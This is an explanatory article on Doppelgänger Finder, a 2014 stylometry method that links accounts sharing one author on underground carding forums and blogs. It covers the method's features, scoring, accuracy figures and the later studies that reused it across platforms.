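# Doppelgänger Finder: linking the accounts of one author on criminal forums by writing style

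## What was Doppelgänger Finder built to find?

Doppelgänger Finder is a method for finding accounts that belong to the same author by comparing their writing styles. Computer scientists Sadia Afroz, Aylin Caliskan-Islam, Ariel Stolerman, Rachel Greenstadt and Damon McCoy published it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2014. They tested it on blogs and on the leaked databases of underground forums, where members trade stolen data, criminal tools and related services. The name comes from these forums, where members call a person's second account a doppelgänger.

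Doppelgänger Finder was built to find which accounts on a forum belong to the same person. An analyst may have a copy of everything the members wrote, perhaps half a million messages under several thousand names. Analysts had sometimes linked accounts by hand. *Doppelgänger Finder* (Afroz, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, 2014) cites the operator of Rustock, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one person's control). By linking his accounts across several leaks, investigators learned how much he earned and whom he dealt with. But a whole forum is too much for anyone to read. The tool compares writing style because easier methods work poorly. Matching usernames fails with people who are hiding, because they don't reuse similar names from site to site as most people do. Matching someone's contacts against another social network doesn't help much either, because ties on a criminal forum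 are mostly brief business dealings.

Stylometry identifies or compares authors by measurable writing habits, such as how often they use commas, function words (words like "to" or "but" that carry grammar more than content) or particular n-grams (runs of n consecutive characters, words or grammatical tags). Its best-known use is authorship attribution, choosing the author of a text from a known set of candidates. Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace did this in the 1960s for twelve disputed *Federalist Papers*. Account linking, a different task, means finding which accounts in a collection share an author, with no list of known pairs to learn from.

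An ordinary attribution program is poorly suited to linking accounts. It would be a classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones into classes) trained on every account in the forum, so its classes would be accounts rather than people. Suppose one person writes as X and as Y. The classifier will assign a new message by that person to whichever account is slightly closer, with no sign that the two are connected. It will correctly assign one of X's old messages to X, but that doesn't help link X to Y. Training also makes the classifier better at telling X from Y, so it gives weight to whatever differs between them and discounts the habits they share.

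Qian and Liu (2013), in *Identifying Multiple Userids of the Same Author*, measured the failure on Amazon book reviewers. A conventional classifier found about one in nine of the true pairs among 10 accounts, and none among 80 or 100. Qian and Liu attributed this partly to having only nine training reviews per account. Their other explanation was that some of the examples labelled as other people's writing are by the author the classifier is learning to recognise, which more text would not fix. Doppelgänger Finder keeps the classifier but changes what it trains on.

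A linking program of this kind scores every pair of accounts and flags the pairs above a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are true pairs, and recall is the share of true pairs that the program flags. In a forum of 100 accounts where 20 people hold two each, 20 of the 4,950 possible pairs are true. If the program flags 25 pairs and 15 of them are true, its precision is 15/25, or 60%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. A higher threshold usually raises precision but lowers recall. Accuracy would be uninformative here, because a program that flagged nothing would be right about 4,930 of the 4,950 pairs, or 99.6%.

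### The four forums

Afroz and colleagues used complete copies of four forums' databases, which unknown parties had uploaded to public file-sharing sites. In the table, "active" members are those who had written at least one message.

| Forum | Main language | Period | Members | Active | Public posts | Private messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antichat | Russian | May 2002–Jun 2010 | 41,036 | 25,871 | 2,160,815 | 194,498 |
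| BlackhatWorld | English | Oct 2005–Mar 2008 | 8,718 | 4,489 | 65,572 | 20,849 |
| Carders | German | Feb 2009–Dec 2010 | 8,425 | 5,328 | 373,143 | 197,067 |
| L33tCrew | German | May 2007–Nov 2009 | 18,834 | 9,528 | 861,459 | 501,915 |

Antichat covered a broad range of trades, from password cracking to email spam. BlackhatWorld specialised in "blackhat" search engine optimisation, meaning illegitimate tricks for raising a website's search ranking. Carders and L33tCrew were markets for stolen payment cards. G DATA's *One of the biggest criminal boards hacked!* (2010) reports that German police busted the "1337 Crew" board in November 2009, the month L33tCrew closed, and that Carders grew more popular afterwards. Afroz and colleagues also saw users move from L33tCrew to Carders in the data, and found 563 email addresses registered on both forums.

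Data from Carders leaked twice. Krebs on Security's *Fraud Bazaar Carders.cc Hacked* (2010) reported the first break-in on 18 May 2010. The Register's *German cybercrime forum hacked* (2010) reported that the stolen data included a database of messages among 5,000 members, along with card details and passwords stolen from fraud victims. Krebs on Security also reported that vigilantes hacked the forum again at Christmas, and it closed. The research data run to December 2010, so they cannot all come from the May leak.

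A full database includes data that outsiders could not collect by crawling the forum, most importantly the private messages. Public posts tend to be short advertisements, often in a set format (Carders prescribed one for thread titles). In private messages, members haggle over prices and discuss the details of what is on offer, sometimes moving to email or a chat service to close the deal. These messages are much closer to ordinary prose, so they suit stylometry better.

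### Rank, trade and the ban on second accounts

A buyer on a criminal forum can't go to the police if the goods don't arrive. In *What do Shepherds and Cybercriminals Have in Common?* (Drexel University, 2013), Afroz describes trust as the limited resource that keeps such forums going. All four forums tried to build trust by giving members ranks.

On Antichat, members awarded each other reputation points. A "Beginner" became "Knowledgeable" at 50 points and a "Guru" at 888. Paid guarantors also vouched for the quality of goods. BlackhatWorld let members trade once they had written more than 40 posts. Carders members needed 50 posts to become Full Members, the lowest rank that could sell tutorials. Selling continuously also required a vendor's licence, which cost at least €150 a month. L33tCrew reserved its third level for members who had proved themselves, partly by handing over at least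 three non-public hacking tools.

These rules help a stylometric method because members have to write in order to trade. On Carders, 431 of the 1,296 Full Members had written at least 4,500 words, roughly the amount the method needs, compared with only 23 of the 4,899 Newbies.

The written rules may overstate how much members had to post before they could reach the market, though. In *Then and Now*, Allodi, Corradin and Massacci rebuilt a German card forum from the May 2010 leak (they call it Carders.de) and checked its rules against members' behaviour. More than half the users of the basic market had entered it before writing the required five posts. Most users of the restricted second tier had got in before their 150th post, including all those whom moderators later banned for double accounts. Banned users had higher reputation scores on average than normal users. Some second accounts will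 therefore have written too little for any comparison of style.

All four forums prohibited second accounts, fairly clearly because a cheat could use one to start again under a clean name or pose as his own competitor. If reputation is a buyer's only protection, such accounts make it worthless. Carders permanently banned 1,849 members, about 22% of its membership, for offences of all kinds, and Antichat banned 3,033. Garg, Afroz and colleagues (2015), in *Computer-Supported Cooperative Crime*, call duplicate accounts the most frequent reason for a ban. That is probably too strong for Carders, at least in its first year. Among traders in the German section, Allodi and colleagues counted 148 users banned for double accounts and 205 banned for "ripping", the forums' word for cheating a trading partner.

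Although forums banned members for holding several accounts, Afroz and colleagues list being banned as one of the main reasons for opening another. Banned members came back under a new name, and sometimes the moderators noticed and banned that account too. Other members used extra accounts to fake demand for their goods and push up the price. Some built up accounts to sell, first raising each one's reputation and linking it to particular products and customers. Others kept a separate brand for each line of business, which also let them protect their identity more carefully when the goods were riskier. Notes on a talk by Afroz, *Finding Doppelgangers*, give the example of selling card numbers under one name and marijuana under another. Many people also held accounts on several forums to reach more buyers and find goods that one forum lacked.

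Afroz and colleagues found these motives by reading the accounts that their method had linked, mostly on Carders, with a preliminary look at L33tCrew and BlackhatWorld. They don't count how often each motive occurred. Their sample also favours accounts with thousands of words of text, so short-lived throwaway accounts are bound to be under-represented. This was partly deliberate, because they were looking for established, well-connected members, whom ordinary spam-account detectors would classify as honest. They also found the reverse case, where several people worked as one organisation across a set of accounts. Stylometry relies on each account having a single author, and they left this case unsolved.

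### What the Carders detector caught

Carders had its own automatic "alter ego" detector. It stored a cookie (a small file that a website leaves in a visitor's browser) listing the accounts that had logged in from that browser. When someone logged in to a second account, the software sent a warning to the moderators and the members concerned. Afroz and colleagues used the warnings to sort 1,692 members, a fifth of everyone registered, into 400 groups.

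Those groups are not reliable enough to serve as ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which accounts belong to the same person. Group sizes ran from 2 to 466, and it is hard to believe that one person ran 466 accounts. Two members who share a computer trigger a warning, and so, according to Afroz and colleagues, do members behind the same proxy, a relay that hides a user's own network address. (A cookie alone would not explain the proxy case, so the tool perhaps looked at addresses too.) Careful criminals are likely to use proxies. Pair 21 in the study is an example of a mistaken match caused by a shared computer. Two people who met in person to do business got a warning for using the same one, and one of them wrote to the other, "You think it is good that they think we are the same."

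The detector also missed pairs of accounts, because anyone who knew about the cookie could log in to the second account from another browser or machine. It was therefore weakest against the people most worth finding. Many of the pairs that Doppelgänger Finder later found had escaped the forum's checks, possibly because their owners took such precautions.

### Where the project came from

In October 2013 Afroz, the paper's first author, was a doctoral student in Greenstadt's Privacy, Security and Automation Lab at Drexel University in Philadelphia. By the time the paper appeared, she had moved to the University of California, Berkeley. Caliskan-Islam and Stolerman were also at Drexel, and McCoy was at George Mason University.

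Members of the lab had already shown in 2009 that people can defeat authorship recognition by changing how they write. They presented this work at the Chaos Communication Congress, the yearly meeting of Germany's Chaos Computer Club, and returned in 2011 to release two programs, JStylo for recognising authors and Anonymouth for helping writers avoid recognition.

The forums came next, in a talk at the congress on 28 December 2012. In the programme entry for *Stylometry and Online Underground Markets*, Caliskan Islam, Greenstadt and Afroz (2012) reported 72% success at attribution so far and said they would look for users with several accounts on one forum, "since these users tend to get banned". In the slides, Afroz, Caliskan Islam and colleagues (2012) listed such users as a challenge because an attribution program treats their accounts as different people, which lowers its measured accuracy.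 The slides listed finding these users as future work but also included a first attempt. For each user, the team took the ten most likely alternative authors as "suspects" and drew a graph with an arrow from the user to each suspect. They ran this on chat logs from associates of SpamIt, another underground forum, because they already knew which of those accounts were duplicates.

Researchers rarely knew which accounts belonged to the same person, so earlier linking studies created artificial pairs by splitting single accounts. Qian and Liu took Amazon users with more than 30 book reviews, divided each test user's reviews into two equal sets, and treated the sets as two accounts. They argued that nobody can reliably label real duplicate accounts by hand, and they considered the halves a realistic substitute. But a person writes both halves of a split account under one name and for one audience,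 and in this case always about books. Someone who opens a second account may be selling something else, or trying not to sound like the first. Afroz and colleagues found that authors are easier to link when they write about similar topics, and that methods tested on split authors did worse on accounts that were really separate.

The researchers therefore looked for accounts that were already separate. They took 200 blogs by 100 people who had listed two blogs on their Google profiles, and checked the authorship by hand. Many of these people wrote about different topics in each blog. For the forums, the researchers used members who had registered on both Carders and L33tCrew with the same email address. A shared address is evidence of a shared owner that doesn't depend on writing style, but people who reuse an address are not trying very hard to hide the connection between their accounts.

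## How does it decide that two accounts have one author?

Doppelgänger Finder takes one account, A, out of the collection, trains a classifier on all the others, and records which of them the classifier assigns A's writing to. If the classifier assigns much of A's writing to B, and much of B's writing to A when B is the account taken out, the two accounts probably have one author. Most of the difficulty is in preparing the text and deciding how much writing must be assigned this way to count as a match.

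### What the program measures

Afroz and colleagues first built an ordinary attribution program for the forums, then reused most of its features (the writing habits it counts) to link accounts. The table shows these features for an invented message, "i'm selling 20 acc0unts, ok?"

| Feature | Example | Number kept for attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Character n-grams, 1–3 long | "s", "se", "sel" | 150 |
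| Number n-grams, 1–3 long | "2", "20" | 110 |
| Grammatical n-grams, 1–3 long | number + noun | 150 |
| Word n-grams, 1–3 long | "i'm selling" | 150 |
| Function words | "i'm" | As many as occur |
| Punctuation and special characters | comma, question mark | As many as occur |
| Word lengths | "selling" has 7 letters | As many as occur |
| Leetspeak share | "acc0unts" | One percentage |

Grammatical n-grams require a tagger, a program that labels each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. The researchers used separate taggers and lists of function words for English, German and Russian. Function words are useful because they vary little with the occasion. Afroz told the 2012 congress that someone writing a thesis will probably use the same function words in chat messages, according to iTnews' *Linguistics identifies anonymous users*. Leetspeak replaces letters with digits and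 symbols, so that "leet" becomes "1337".

To see which features separated authors best, the researchers calculated an information gain ratio for each:

IGR(F) = (H(A) − H(A|F)) / H(F)

H(A) is the uncertainty about who wrote a text, measured as Shannon entropy, and H(A|F) is the uncertainty left after learning the value of feature F. Dividing by H(F) stops a feature from scoring well merely because it takes many values. Punctuation ranked high in all three languages. The top feature for the German forums was the trigram "mfg", short for *Mit freundlichen Grüßen* ("with kind regards"), and for the Russian forums it was the letter ё, which many Russians write as a plain е. Some of these habits are easy to change, such as using a particular sign-off.

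More features don't always help. In *Fighting Authorship Linkability with Crowdsourcing*, Almishari, Oguz and Tsudik (2014) matched sets of five Yelp reviews to 40 possible authors. They found the right author 91% of the time using letter trigrams alone, but only 52.5% of the time using a standard set of 22 features. They suspected that with so little text the extra features mostly added noise. They also used a plain statistical distance, which can't learn to ignore a useless feature as a classifier can. Doppelgänger Finder, which has thousands of words per account, did best with all its features.

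Researchers still use features like these. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) puts the feature values into a structured description, which guides a large language model as it compares a text with each candidate author.

### Removing the merchandise

Much of what the busiest traders post is stolen card details, passwords or program code, often in lines with labels such as "CCNumber", rather than prose. If X and Y both sell card data, their listings look alike and the classifier confuses the two. The program therefore removes listings before it measures anything.

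The filter relies on listings being repetitive and lacking verbs. After tagging, most lines of a card listing reduce to the same pattern, a noun followed by a number. The filter compares tagged sentences by their Jaccard distance, which is one minus the share of their combined elements that both contain. To allow for tagging mistakes, it treats sentences less than 0.5 apart as the same pattern. It removes patterns that recur more than three times and contain no verb.

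To test the filter, Afroz and colleagues labelled 10,000 random public posts from Carders by hand and found products in 312. The filter caught 255 of these (81.7%), with a false positive rate of 2.5%. Because nearly all the posts were conversation, that rate amounts to about 240 posts, roughly half of everything the filter flagged. The researchers regard such mistakes as fairly harmless because they only remove some extra text. That seems right for most accounts, though an account near the minimum length could drop out of the analysis.

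Afroz and colleagues' 2012 slides show one mistake, a chatty Turkish message about a program for sending insults over MSN Messenger. A tagger for another language probably missed its verbs. The filter probably also misses listings written in full sentences, such as the slides' advertisement for card skimmers (devices that copy bank cards at cash machines).

It isn't clear how much the filter helped by itself. The 2014 paper reports a 10–15% gain from the filter in one passage, but elsewhere gives the same figure for the filter and the new features together.

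Afroz and McCoy returned to the problem in 2017 with Durrett, Kummerfeld and others. *Identifying Products in Online Cybercrime Marketplaces* describes programs trained on hand-labelled posts to pick out the words for the products on sale. Their accuracy fell sharply on crime forums they hadn't been trained on. The 2014 filter isn't trained on labelled posts, so it can't fail in quite the same way, but the published test covers only Carders.

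### How much text attribution needs

The researchers attributed documents to authors with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between one author's documents and another's. They tested it with ten-fold cross-validation. In each of ten rounds, they held back one random 500-word document per author, trained the classifier on the rest, and checked whether it assigned the held-back documents correctly.

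Accuracy rose with the amount of training text and levelled off at about 4,500 words per author, which became the minimum for the linking experiments too. In the 2012 slides the minimum was 5,000, and the team used 6,500 to be safe. The requirement excludes most forum members. The paper's counts by rank add up to only 682 of Carders' 8,425 members with at least 4,500 words, or about 8%. The share was also about 8% on L33tCrew, but 4% on Antichat and just over 1% on BlackhatWorld.

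The figure of 4,500 words is an average, and the number needed varies a good deal between authors. Eder (2017), in *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution*, tested random samples of increasing length from 100 English and 100 Polish novels. For many books, fewer than 2,000 words were enough, well below the 5,000 he had proposed two years earlier. But his classifiers attributed a few books, including Robert Louis Stevenson's *Catriona*, incorrectly at every length. Some forum members may likewise be recognisable from far fewer than 4,500 words, and a few may not be recognisable at all.

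The results for each forum follow. Precision here means the share of the documents assigned to an author that the author really wrote, averaged over all authors.

| Forum | Authors, public posts | Precision | Authors, private messages | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antichat | 1,459 | 44.4% | 25 | 84% |
| BlackhatWorld | 81 | 72% | 35 | 80.7% |
| Carders | 346 | 60.3% | 210 | 82.8% |
| L33tCrew | 1,215 | 68.8% | 479 | 77.2% |

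Accuracy was 77.2–84% on private messages. For public posts, the paper's text gives a range of 60.3–72%, but omits the 44.4% for Antichat shown in its table. This makes the method look more consistent across languages than it was. Even 44.4% is far better than chance, since guessing among 1,459 authors would succeed less than once in a thousand tries.

The number of authors can't explain much of Antichat's poor result, because L33tCrew had nearly as many and its results were far better. Afroz and colleagues attribute the poor result to the Russian tagger, which they found particularly inaccurate on Antichat's text. They also suggest that the German forums were easier because their members wrote about a narrower range of topics, or perhaps because of the language itself.

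The researchers got no meaningful results on a fifth forum, BadhackerZ, and left it out. Its members mostly wrote Hindi in English letters, and the researchers had no tagger for the mixture. They conclude that stylometry will work in other languages given a good tagger and a list of function words. This is plausible, but the missing tagger may not fully explain the failure, since character n-grams and punctuation don't need one. By the counts in the slides, BadhackerZ had about seven public posts per active member, half as many as BlackhatWorld, so there may have been too little text.

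The team had also tried machine translation. In the slides, accuracy on Carders' public posts was highest when the team translated them into English and used English features. iTnews reported that accuracy rose from 66% to around 80%. But leetspeak doesn't translate, and slang often came out garbled. For the 2014 paper, the researchers used features in each forum's own language.

Attribution is easier when the program can name several candidates. In a test with 50 authors from each forum, the right author was among the top ten for up to 96% of private messages and 90% of public ones. A shortlist may be enough for an investigator who plans to read the candidates' messages anyway.

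### The linking procedure

Linking uses the same kinds of features in a different arrangement. The steps are:

1. Extract the features again, without the word n-grams, which slowed the program and didn't improve it. Keep every other n-gram instead of only the commonest ones. If one author uses a rare letter pair and another never does, that difference may help to tell them apart.
2. Add a weight of 10 to the feature frequencies, to widen the gap between features that an author uses and features that he doesn't. (Adding 10 to the zeros as well would leave every gap unchanged, so presumably only features that occur receive the weight.)
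3. Compress the features with principal component analysis, which finds combinations of features that vary together across the documents. Each combination has an eigenvalue, λ, that measures how much of the variation it accounts for. Starting from the largest, keep enough combinations that their eigenvalues add up to more than 99.9% of the total.
4. Remove account A and train a logistic regression classifier on all the other accounts. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the totals into a probability for each account. An "L1" penalty on large weights pushes many of them to zero.
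5. Give the classifier each of A's documents and average the probabilities that it assigns to B. For n documents, Pr(A → B) = (1/n) × the sum of Pr(B wrote document x) over all of them.
6. Put A back, and repeat steps 4 and 5 for every other account. This supplies Pr(B → A).
7. Combine the two probabilities into one score and flag the pair if the score exceeds the threshold.

The compression matters because a hundred accounts can produce over 100,000 features. It is also drastic, since the differences among 900 documents fit in at most 899 dimensions, however many features there are.

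Ordinary attribution can't link accounts because it would attribute account A's text to A itself. With A removed from training, the classifier has to spread the probability over the remaining accounts, and a second account by the same person should get an unusually large share. Training requires no known pairs, because the only labels are the account names.

Koppel and Winter use a related idea in *Determining if two documents are written by the same author*. For many random selections of features, they test whether one document is more similar to the other than to any of a background set of "impostors". In Doppelgänger Finder, the forum's other members serve as the impostors.

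Afroz and colleagues tried three ways of combining the probabilities:

- Product: Pr(A → B) × Pr(B → A)
- Average: (Pr(A → B) + Pr(B → A)) / 2
- Squared average: (Pr(A → B)² + Pr(B → A)²) / 2

All three gave similar precision and recall. The researchers chose the product because it did slightly better at high recall.

### A worked example

An invented forum has 100 accounts and a threshold of 0.004, which worked best on one of the sets of blogs. When the program removes A, the classifier gives B a 0.30 probability of having written A's documents. When it removes B, A gets 0.20 for B's documents. For another pair, C and D, the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.005. For the last pair, the classifier cannot distinguish between the candidates and spreads the probability evenly over the 99 remaining accounts.

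| Pair | One way | Other way | Product | Average | Squared average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.065 |
| C and D | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.0015 | 0.1525 | 0.045 |
| Even spread | 0.0101 | 0.0101 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.0001 |

With the product, the program flags A and B but not C and D. C's writing may resemble D's more than anyone else's, but D's resembles several other people's more than C's. The average would give C and D a higher score than a pair with 0.15 in both directions, but the product scores the balanced pair much higher (0.0225 against 0.0015).

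A score of 0.06 is about 600 times the 0.0001 that an even spread would give. It doesn't mean a 6% chance that A and B share an author. A pair with equal values in both directions reaches the threshold of 0.004 when each value is about 0.063, or about six times an even share.

That comparison depends on the size of the forum. With 1,000 accounts, an even share is about 0.001, so 0.063 is 63 times an even share and the same threshold is much stricter. Reducing the threshold in proportion would give about 0.00004. This probably overcorrects, because most of the extra accounts will have a style nothing like A's and will take hardly any probability from B. There is no formula for the right value. Afroz and colleagues recommend plotting the scores and checking pairs by hand, starting with the highest scores.

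### When someone has three accounts

The procedure works best for people with exactly two accounts. Suppose that whenever the program removes one of a person's accounts, the classifier assigns a total probability of 0.60 to that person's remaining accounts. If the person has two accounts, A and B, each receives 0.60 when the other is removed, and the pair scores 0.60 × 0.60, or 0.36. If the person also owns a third account, E, then B and E share the 0.60 when the program removes A. If the probability is always split equally, each pair scores 0.30 × 0.30, or 0.09.

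With an even split across m accounts, each pair scores (0.60 / (m − 1))². At eleven accounts this falls below 0.004, so the program would flag none of them, although it recognises the style as well as before. Real splits will be uneven, so some pairs would stay above the threshold longer than others, but scores still fall most for the people with the most accounts.

Afroz and colleagues don't discuss this effect. They do say that if A matches B and B matches C, all three accounts belong to one author. This rule can recover a pair that fell below the threshold, but one false match is enough to merge two people's accounts. Another remedy would be to remove B along with A once the program has linked them, then run A's documents again, so that E no longer shares with B.

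### Are the two probabilities independent?

Afroz and colleagues justify multiplying the two probabilities partly by calling them independent. Their reason is that A was absent from training when the program calculated Pr(A → B), and B was absent for Pr(B → A), but these absences don't make the probabilities independent.

In *Utilizing Independence of Multimodal Biometric Matchers*, Tulyakov and Govindaraju define two classifiers as independent if, for any given class, the joint density of their scores is the product of the separate densities, p(s₁, s₂) = p(s₁) × p(s₂). Once the class is known, one score then gives no further information about the other. A fingerprint matcher and a face matcher may meet this condition, but classifiers that work on the same input usually don't.

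Doppelgänger Finder calculates both probabilities from the same two bodies of writing, with the training and test roles reversed. In a forum of 100 accounts, each training set contains 99 accounts, and the two sets share 98 of them. The program also runs the principal component analysis once, on all the accounts, before removing any. If two strangers both sell phones and sign off with "mfg", both probabilities are likely to rise, so agreement between the probabilities is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Even if they were independent, their product would be the chance that the program attributes a document of A's to B and a document of B's to A, not the probability that A and B are one person.

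The product can still be a good score because it is high only when the match is strong in both directions. The method might attribute documents from many accounts to one with a bland style, but attribute few of that account's documents to the others, and the product gives such pairs a low score. But a single low value can also give a low score to two accounts that do share an author. Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998), in *On Combining Classifiers*, call the product rule "severe" for this reason. Adding the scores worked better in their experiments, and their analysis showed that errors in the individual estimates affect a sum less. That would favour the average, but all three formulas performed about equally on Afroz and colleagues' data, so the choice probably matters little.

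### Running cost

The program trains one classifier per account, and the classifiers can run in parallel. On a quad-core MacBook Pro, 100 blogs took about 10 minutes and the forum experiment about 35. Running time grows faster than the number of accounts, because doubling the accounts doubles both the number of classifiers and the number of accounts each is trained on. If time grows with the square of the number of accounts, processing the 1,215 L33tCrew members with enough public text would take about a day on the same laptop.

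## How accurate was it, and how well has it carried over to other data?

On blogs, Doppelgänger Finder found more than nine in ten of the true pairs, and about one in ten of the pairs it flagged were wrong. It did somewhat worse across two criminal forums. It was built to find pairs within a single forum, but nobody knows how many it missed there.

### Blogs

Afroz and colleagues split their 200 blogs into two sets of 100, each with 50 true pairs. They used the first set to choose features and a scoring formula, and the second to check whether the results held on new data. The table also includes the test across two forums.

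| Test | Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of blogs | 0.004 | 90% | 94% |
| | 0.01 | 91% | 82% |
| | 0.04 | 100% | 64% |
| Second set of blogs | 0.003 | 90% | 92% |
| | 0.004 | 95% | 88% |
| | 0.01 | 95% | 78% |
| | 0.04 | 100% | 46% |
| L33tCrew and Carders | 0.004 | 85% | 82% |
| | 0.01 | 87% | 71% |
| | 0.04 | 92% | 39% |

The abstract reports 90% precision and 94% recall, but this result comes from the first set, so it slightly overstates the method's accuracy. On the second set, the method reached 90% precision and 92% recall only when the threshold was lowered to 0.003, which an analyst with no known pairs wouldn't know to do. The fairest figures are probably the 95% precision and 88% recall from applying the first set's best threshold to the second set. These are still very good, considering that only one in 99 of the possible pairs was a true match.

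Afroz and colleagues compared the program with two simpler methods based on the straight-line distance between two blogs' feature values. One flagged every pair closer than some cut-off, and the other trained a classifier on the distances between known pairs. Both did much worse, and the trained one did about as well as guessing. A clustering method grouped only 6 of the 50 pairs. But they gave the distance methods the features that suited their own program and didn't try other features or weightings, as they acknowledge. A tuned distance method might have narrowed the gap.

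### Across two forums

On L33tCrew and Carders, 882 active accounts had an email address that appeared on both forums, and 179 of these accounts had more than 4,500 words. Only 28 people had written that much on both forums. Their 56 accounts formed the true pairs, and the other 123 served as distractors.

At a threshold of 0.004, the program flagged 27 pairs, of which 23 were true and 4 false, and it missed 5 true pairs. Precision was 85% and recall was 82%. The best threshold from the first set of blogs also worked here, in another language and on another kind of writing, which is encouraging. But the sample had only 28 true pairs, so the 95% confidence interval for recall is wide, from about 64% to 92%.

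Some of the four false matches may have been correct. A match counted as false if the two accounts had different email addresses, but one person can have two addresses. If any of these pairs had the same owner, the true precision was higher than 85%.

The recall figure is probably too high for the people an investigator cares about, since members who reused an address weren't trying hard to hide. Many of them probably carried on the same business in the same language on Carders and had little reason to change their sign-offs or goods.

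### Inside Carders

For the third test, Afroz and colleagues ran the program on the 221 Carders members with at least 4,500 words of private messages, fewer than 3% of the forum's registered members. These members form 24,310 possible pairs. The highest score was 0.806, and scores fell almost to zero after the 50 highest-scoring pairs. The researchers had no list of which accounts belonged to the same person, so they read the messages and account details of the 21 pairs that scored above 0.05.

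| Verdict | Pairs | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1–3, 5, 6, 8–11, 16 | A contact number or chat nickname in common |
| Probably true | 4, 7, 12 | Similar goods or sign-offs, but no proof |
| Unclear | 13, 15 | Some details matched and others didn't |
| Probably false | 14, 17, 19 | Little in common, but no proof of two owners |
| False | 18, 20, 21 | Different contact numbers and signatures, or dealings with each other |

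The 12 highest-scoring pairs were all true or probably true. Below them, only one pair in nine was clearly true. The researchers also read three pairs with scores of 0.01 or less and judged them all false.

In pair 1, one member asked the administrators to return his other account and told people it was his. Pair 8 led to a third account, which had too little text for the program to test. One of the pair had used it to write two messages, in Turkish and English, and had given his other username. Both accounts in the pair used disposable email addresses, so their owner was taking some care. The evidence for the probable pairs was much weaker. In pair 12, both members signed off with "peace", which was rare on the forum, and both were interested in cannabis.

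Pair 21 is recorded as false, but the program may have been right about the writing. The accounts belonged to the two associates who had set off the forum's own detector by using the same computer. They also mentioned each other by name to customers, and Afroz and colleagues concluded that they shared both accounts. If each man wrote under both names, the writing in the two accounts would be similar.

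Of the 21 pairs, 10 (48%) were clearly true, or 13 (62%) including the probable ones. Both figures are well below the 92% precision in the two-forum test, which used a slightly lower threshold. True pairs may have been rarer within Carders, which would lower precision because even a forum with few true pairs has thousands of false ones that could be matched by mistake. An analyst who started with the highest scores, as the researchers recommend, would still have got 12 good leads before the first doubtful one.

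The mistakes matter more if the analyst also chains matching pairs together, treating pairs that share an account as the work of one person. Judging by the paper's table, pairs 8 and 18 share an account. Pair 8 is true and pair 18 is false, so chaining them would add a stranger's account to the first person's. Pairs 15, 16 and 17 also seem to overlap, and chaining them would attribute all four of their accounts to one person, even though pair 17 is probably false.

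### Was the hand check independent?

Some of the evidence that confirmed the pairs may also have raised their scores. Nine of the ten true pairs shared a number for ICQ, a chat service that traders used to settle details, and the number appeared in their private messages. The program counts runs of up to three digits, so a repeated ICQ number could make two accounts look more alike. Signatures could have the same effect, since "mfg" was one of the most distinctive features on the German forums, and so could product names, which contribute character n-grams. This is an inference, because Afroz and colleagues didn't measure how much any of these contributed. They don't report removing contact numbers or signatures, though the product filter may have caught some.

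A shared private number is still strong evidence that two accounts have one owner, but the program may have linked them by details the owner forgot to change rather than by his style. Afroz and colleagues point out that a simple search for matching contact details could find some of the pairs. If such a search would have found nine of the ten confirmed pairs, stylometry added less than it would seem from the total. Stylometry would be most useful for linking the accounts of people who keep a separate number for each, but a reader can hardly ever confirm those pairs. Running the program again with every number and sign-off deleted would have helped to show how much it relied on style.

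Recall within Carders is unknown because the researchers read only the top of the list. In the two-forum test, the method found only 11 of the 28 true pairs at a threshold of 0.04, and the Carders cut-off of 0.05 was stricter. If recall was similar, the 10 to 13 pairs found within Carders would be part of a total of about 25 to 35. This is a rough guess, since the Carders test used only private messages, which are easier to attribute. It also leaves out the more than 97% of members who hadn't written enough private messages to be included.

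### Accounts on different platforms

People close to the original team were the first to reuse the method. *Blogs and Twitter Feeds* (Overdorf, Dutko and Greenstadt, 2014) adapted it to match bloggers with their Twitter accounts. Ordinary attribution among 15 authors was right 93% of the time when it trained and tested on blogs, but only 32% of the time when it trained on blogs and tested on tweets. The adapted Doppelgänger Finder reached 89% over three trials, which would be 40 correct matches out of 45. However, it had the advantage of using much more of each person's Twitter writing than the ordinary method, which was given 30 tweets at a time.

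*Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments* (Overdorf and Greenstadt, 2016) repeated the work with up to 50 authors and added Reddit. The accuracy of ordinary attribution fell from 83.5% within a platform to 34.3% across platforms. By the paper's measure, an author's blog differed from the same author's tweets almost four times as much as one half of the blog differed from the other. Discarding the features that changed most between platforms made the results worse, because those features also best separated one author from another.

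Their remedies raised accuracy to as much as 70%, according to the abstract. They also write that, with enough text, the adapted Doppelgänger Finder was more accurate across platforms than ordinary attribution was within one, which suggests a figure above 70%. Using the original's added weight and principal component analysis, separately or together, made no notable difference. They attribute the improvement mainly to combining two classifiers. A blogger's style changes differently from blogs to tweets than from tweets to blogs, so the two classifiers tend to make different mistakes. This is a better argument for multiplying the two probabilities than the claim that they are independent.

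In both studies, everyone had an account on each platform, and the program only had to choose the best match. It never had to decide whether someone had a second account, and most forum members don't. The original program uses a threshold to make that decision, so these accuracy figures can't be compared with the 85% and 82% from the forums.

Overdorf and Greenstadt also tested three people who had written in disguise and later admitted it. Each test had ten candidates and used methods from the adapted program. They identified the author of the blog *Fake Steve Jobs* in 70% to 100% of attempts, but the author of a parody Twitter account called Invisible Obama in 22% at best, perhaps because his blog supplied only 2,500 words. The novelist behind the pen name Claire North had 171,000 words of blog posts under another name, so a shortage of text can't explain why the best method attributed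 her tweets to her only 5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Three cases are too few to establish a rate, but they are the only ones in either study where the writer was trying not to be recognised.

### Split accounts and copied text

*Hi Doppelgänger* (Pennekamp, Henze and colleagues, 2019) extended the program to reader comments on the websites of the *Guardian*, *Spiegel* and *Zeit*, where one person might use several accounts to make an opinion look popular. It added features such as the use of emoticons and hashtags, and a method for setting the threshold automatically. The method splits known accounts in two, finds the threshold that best reunites the halves, and applies it to the real accounts.

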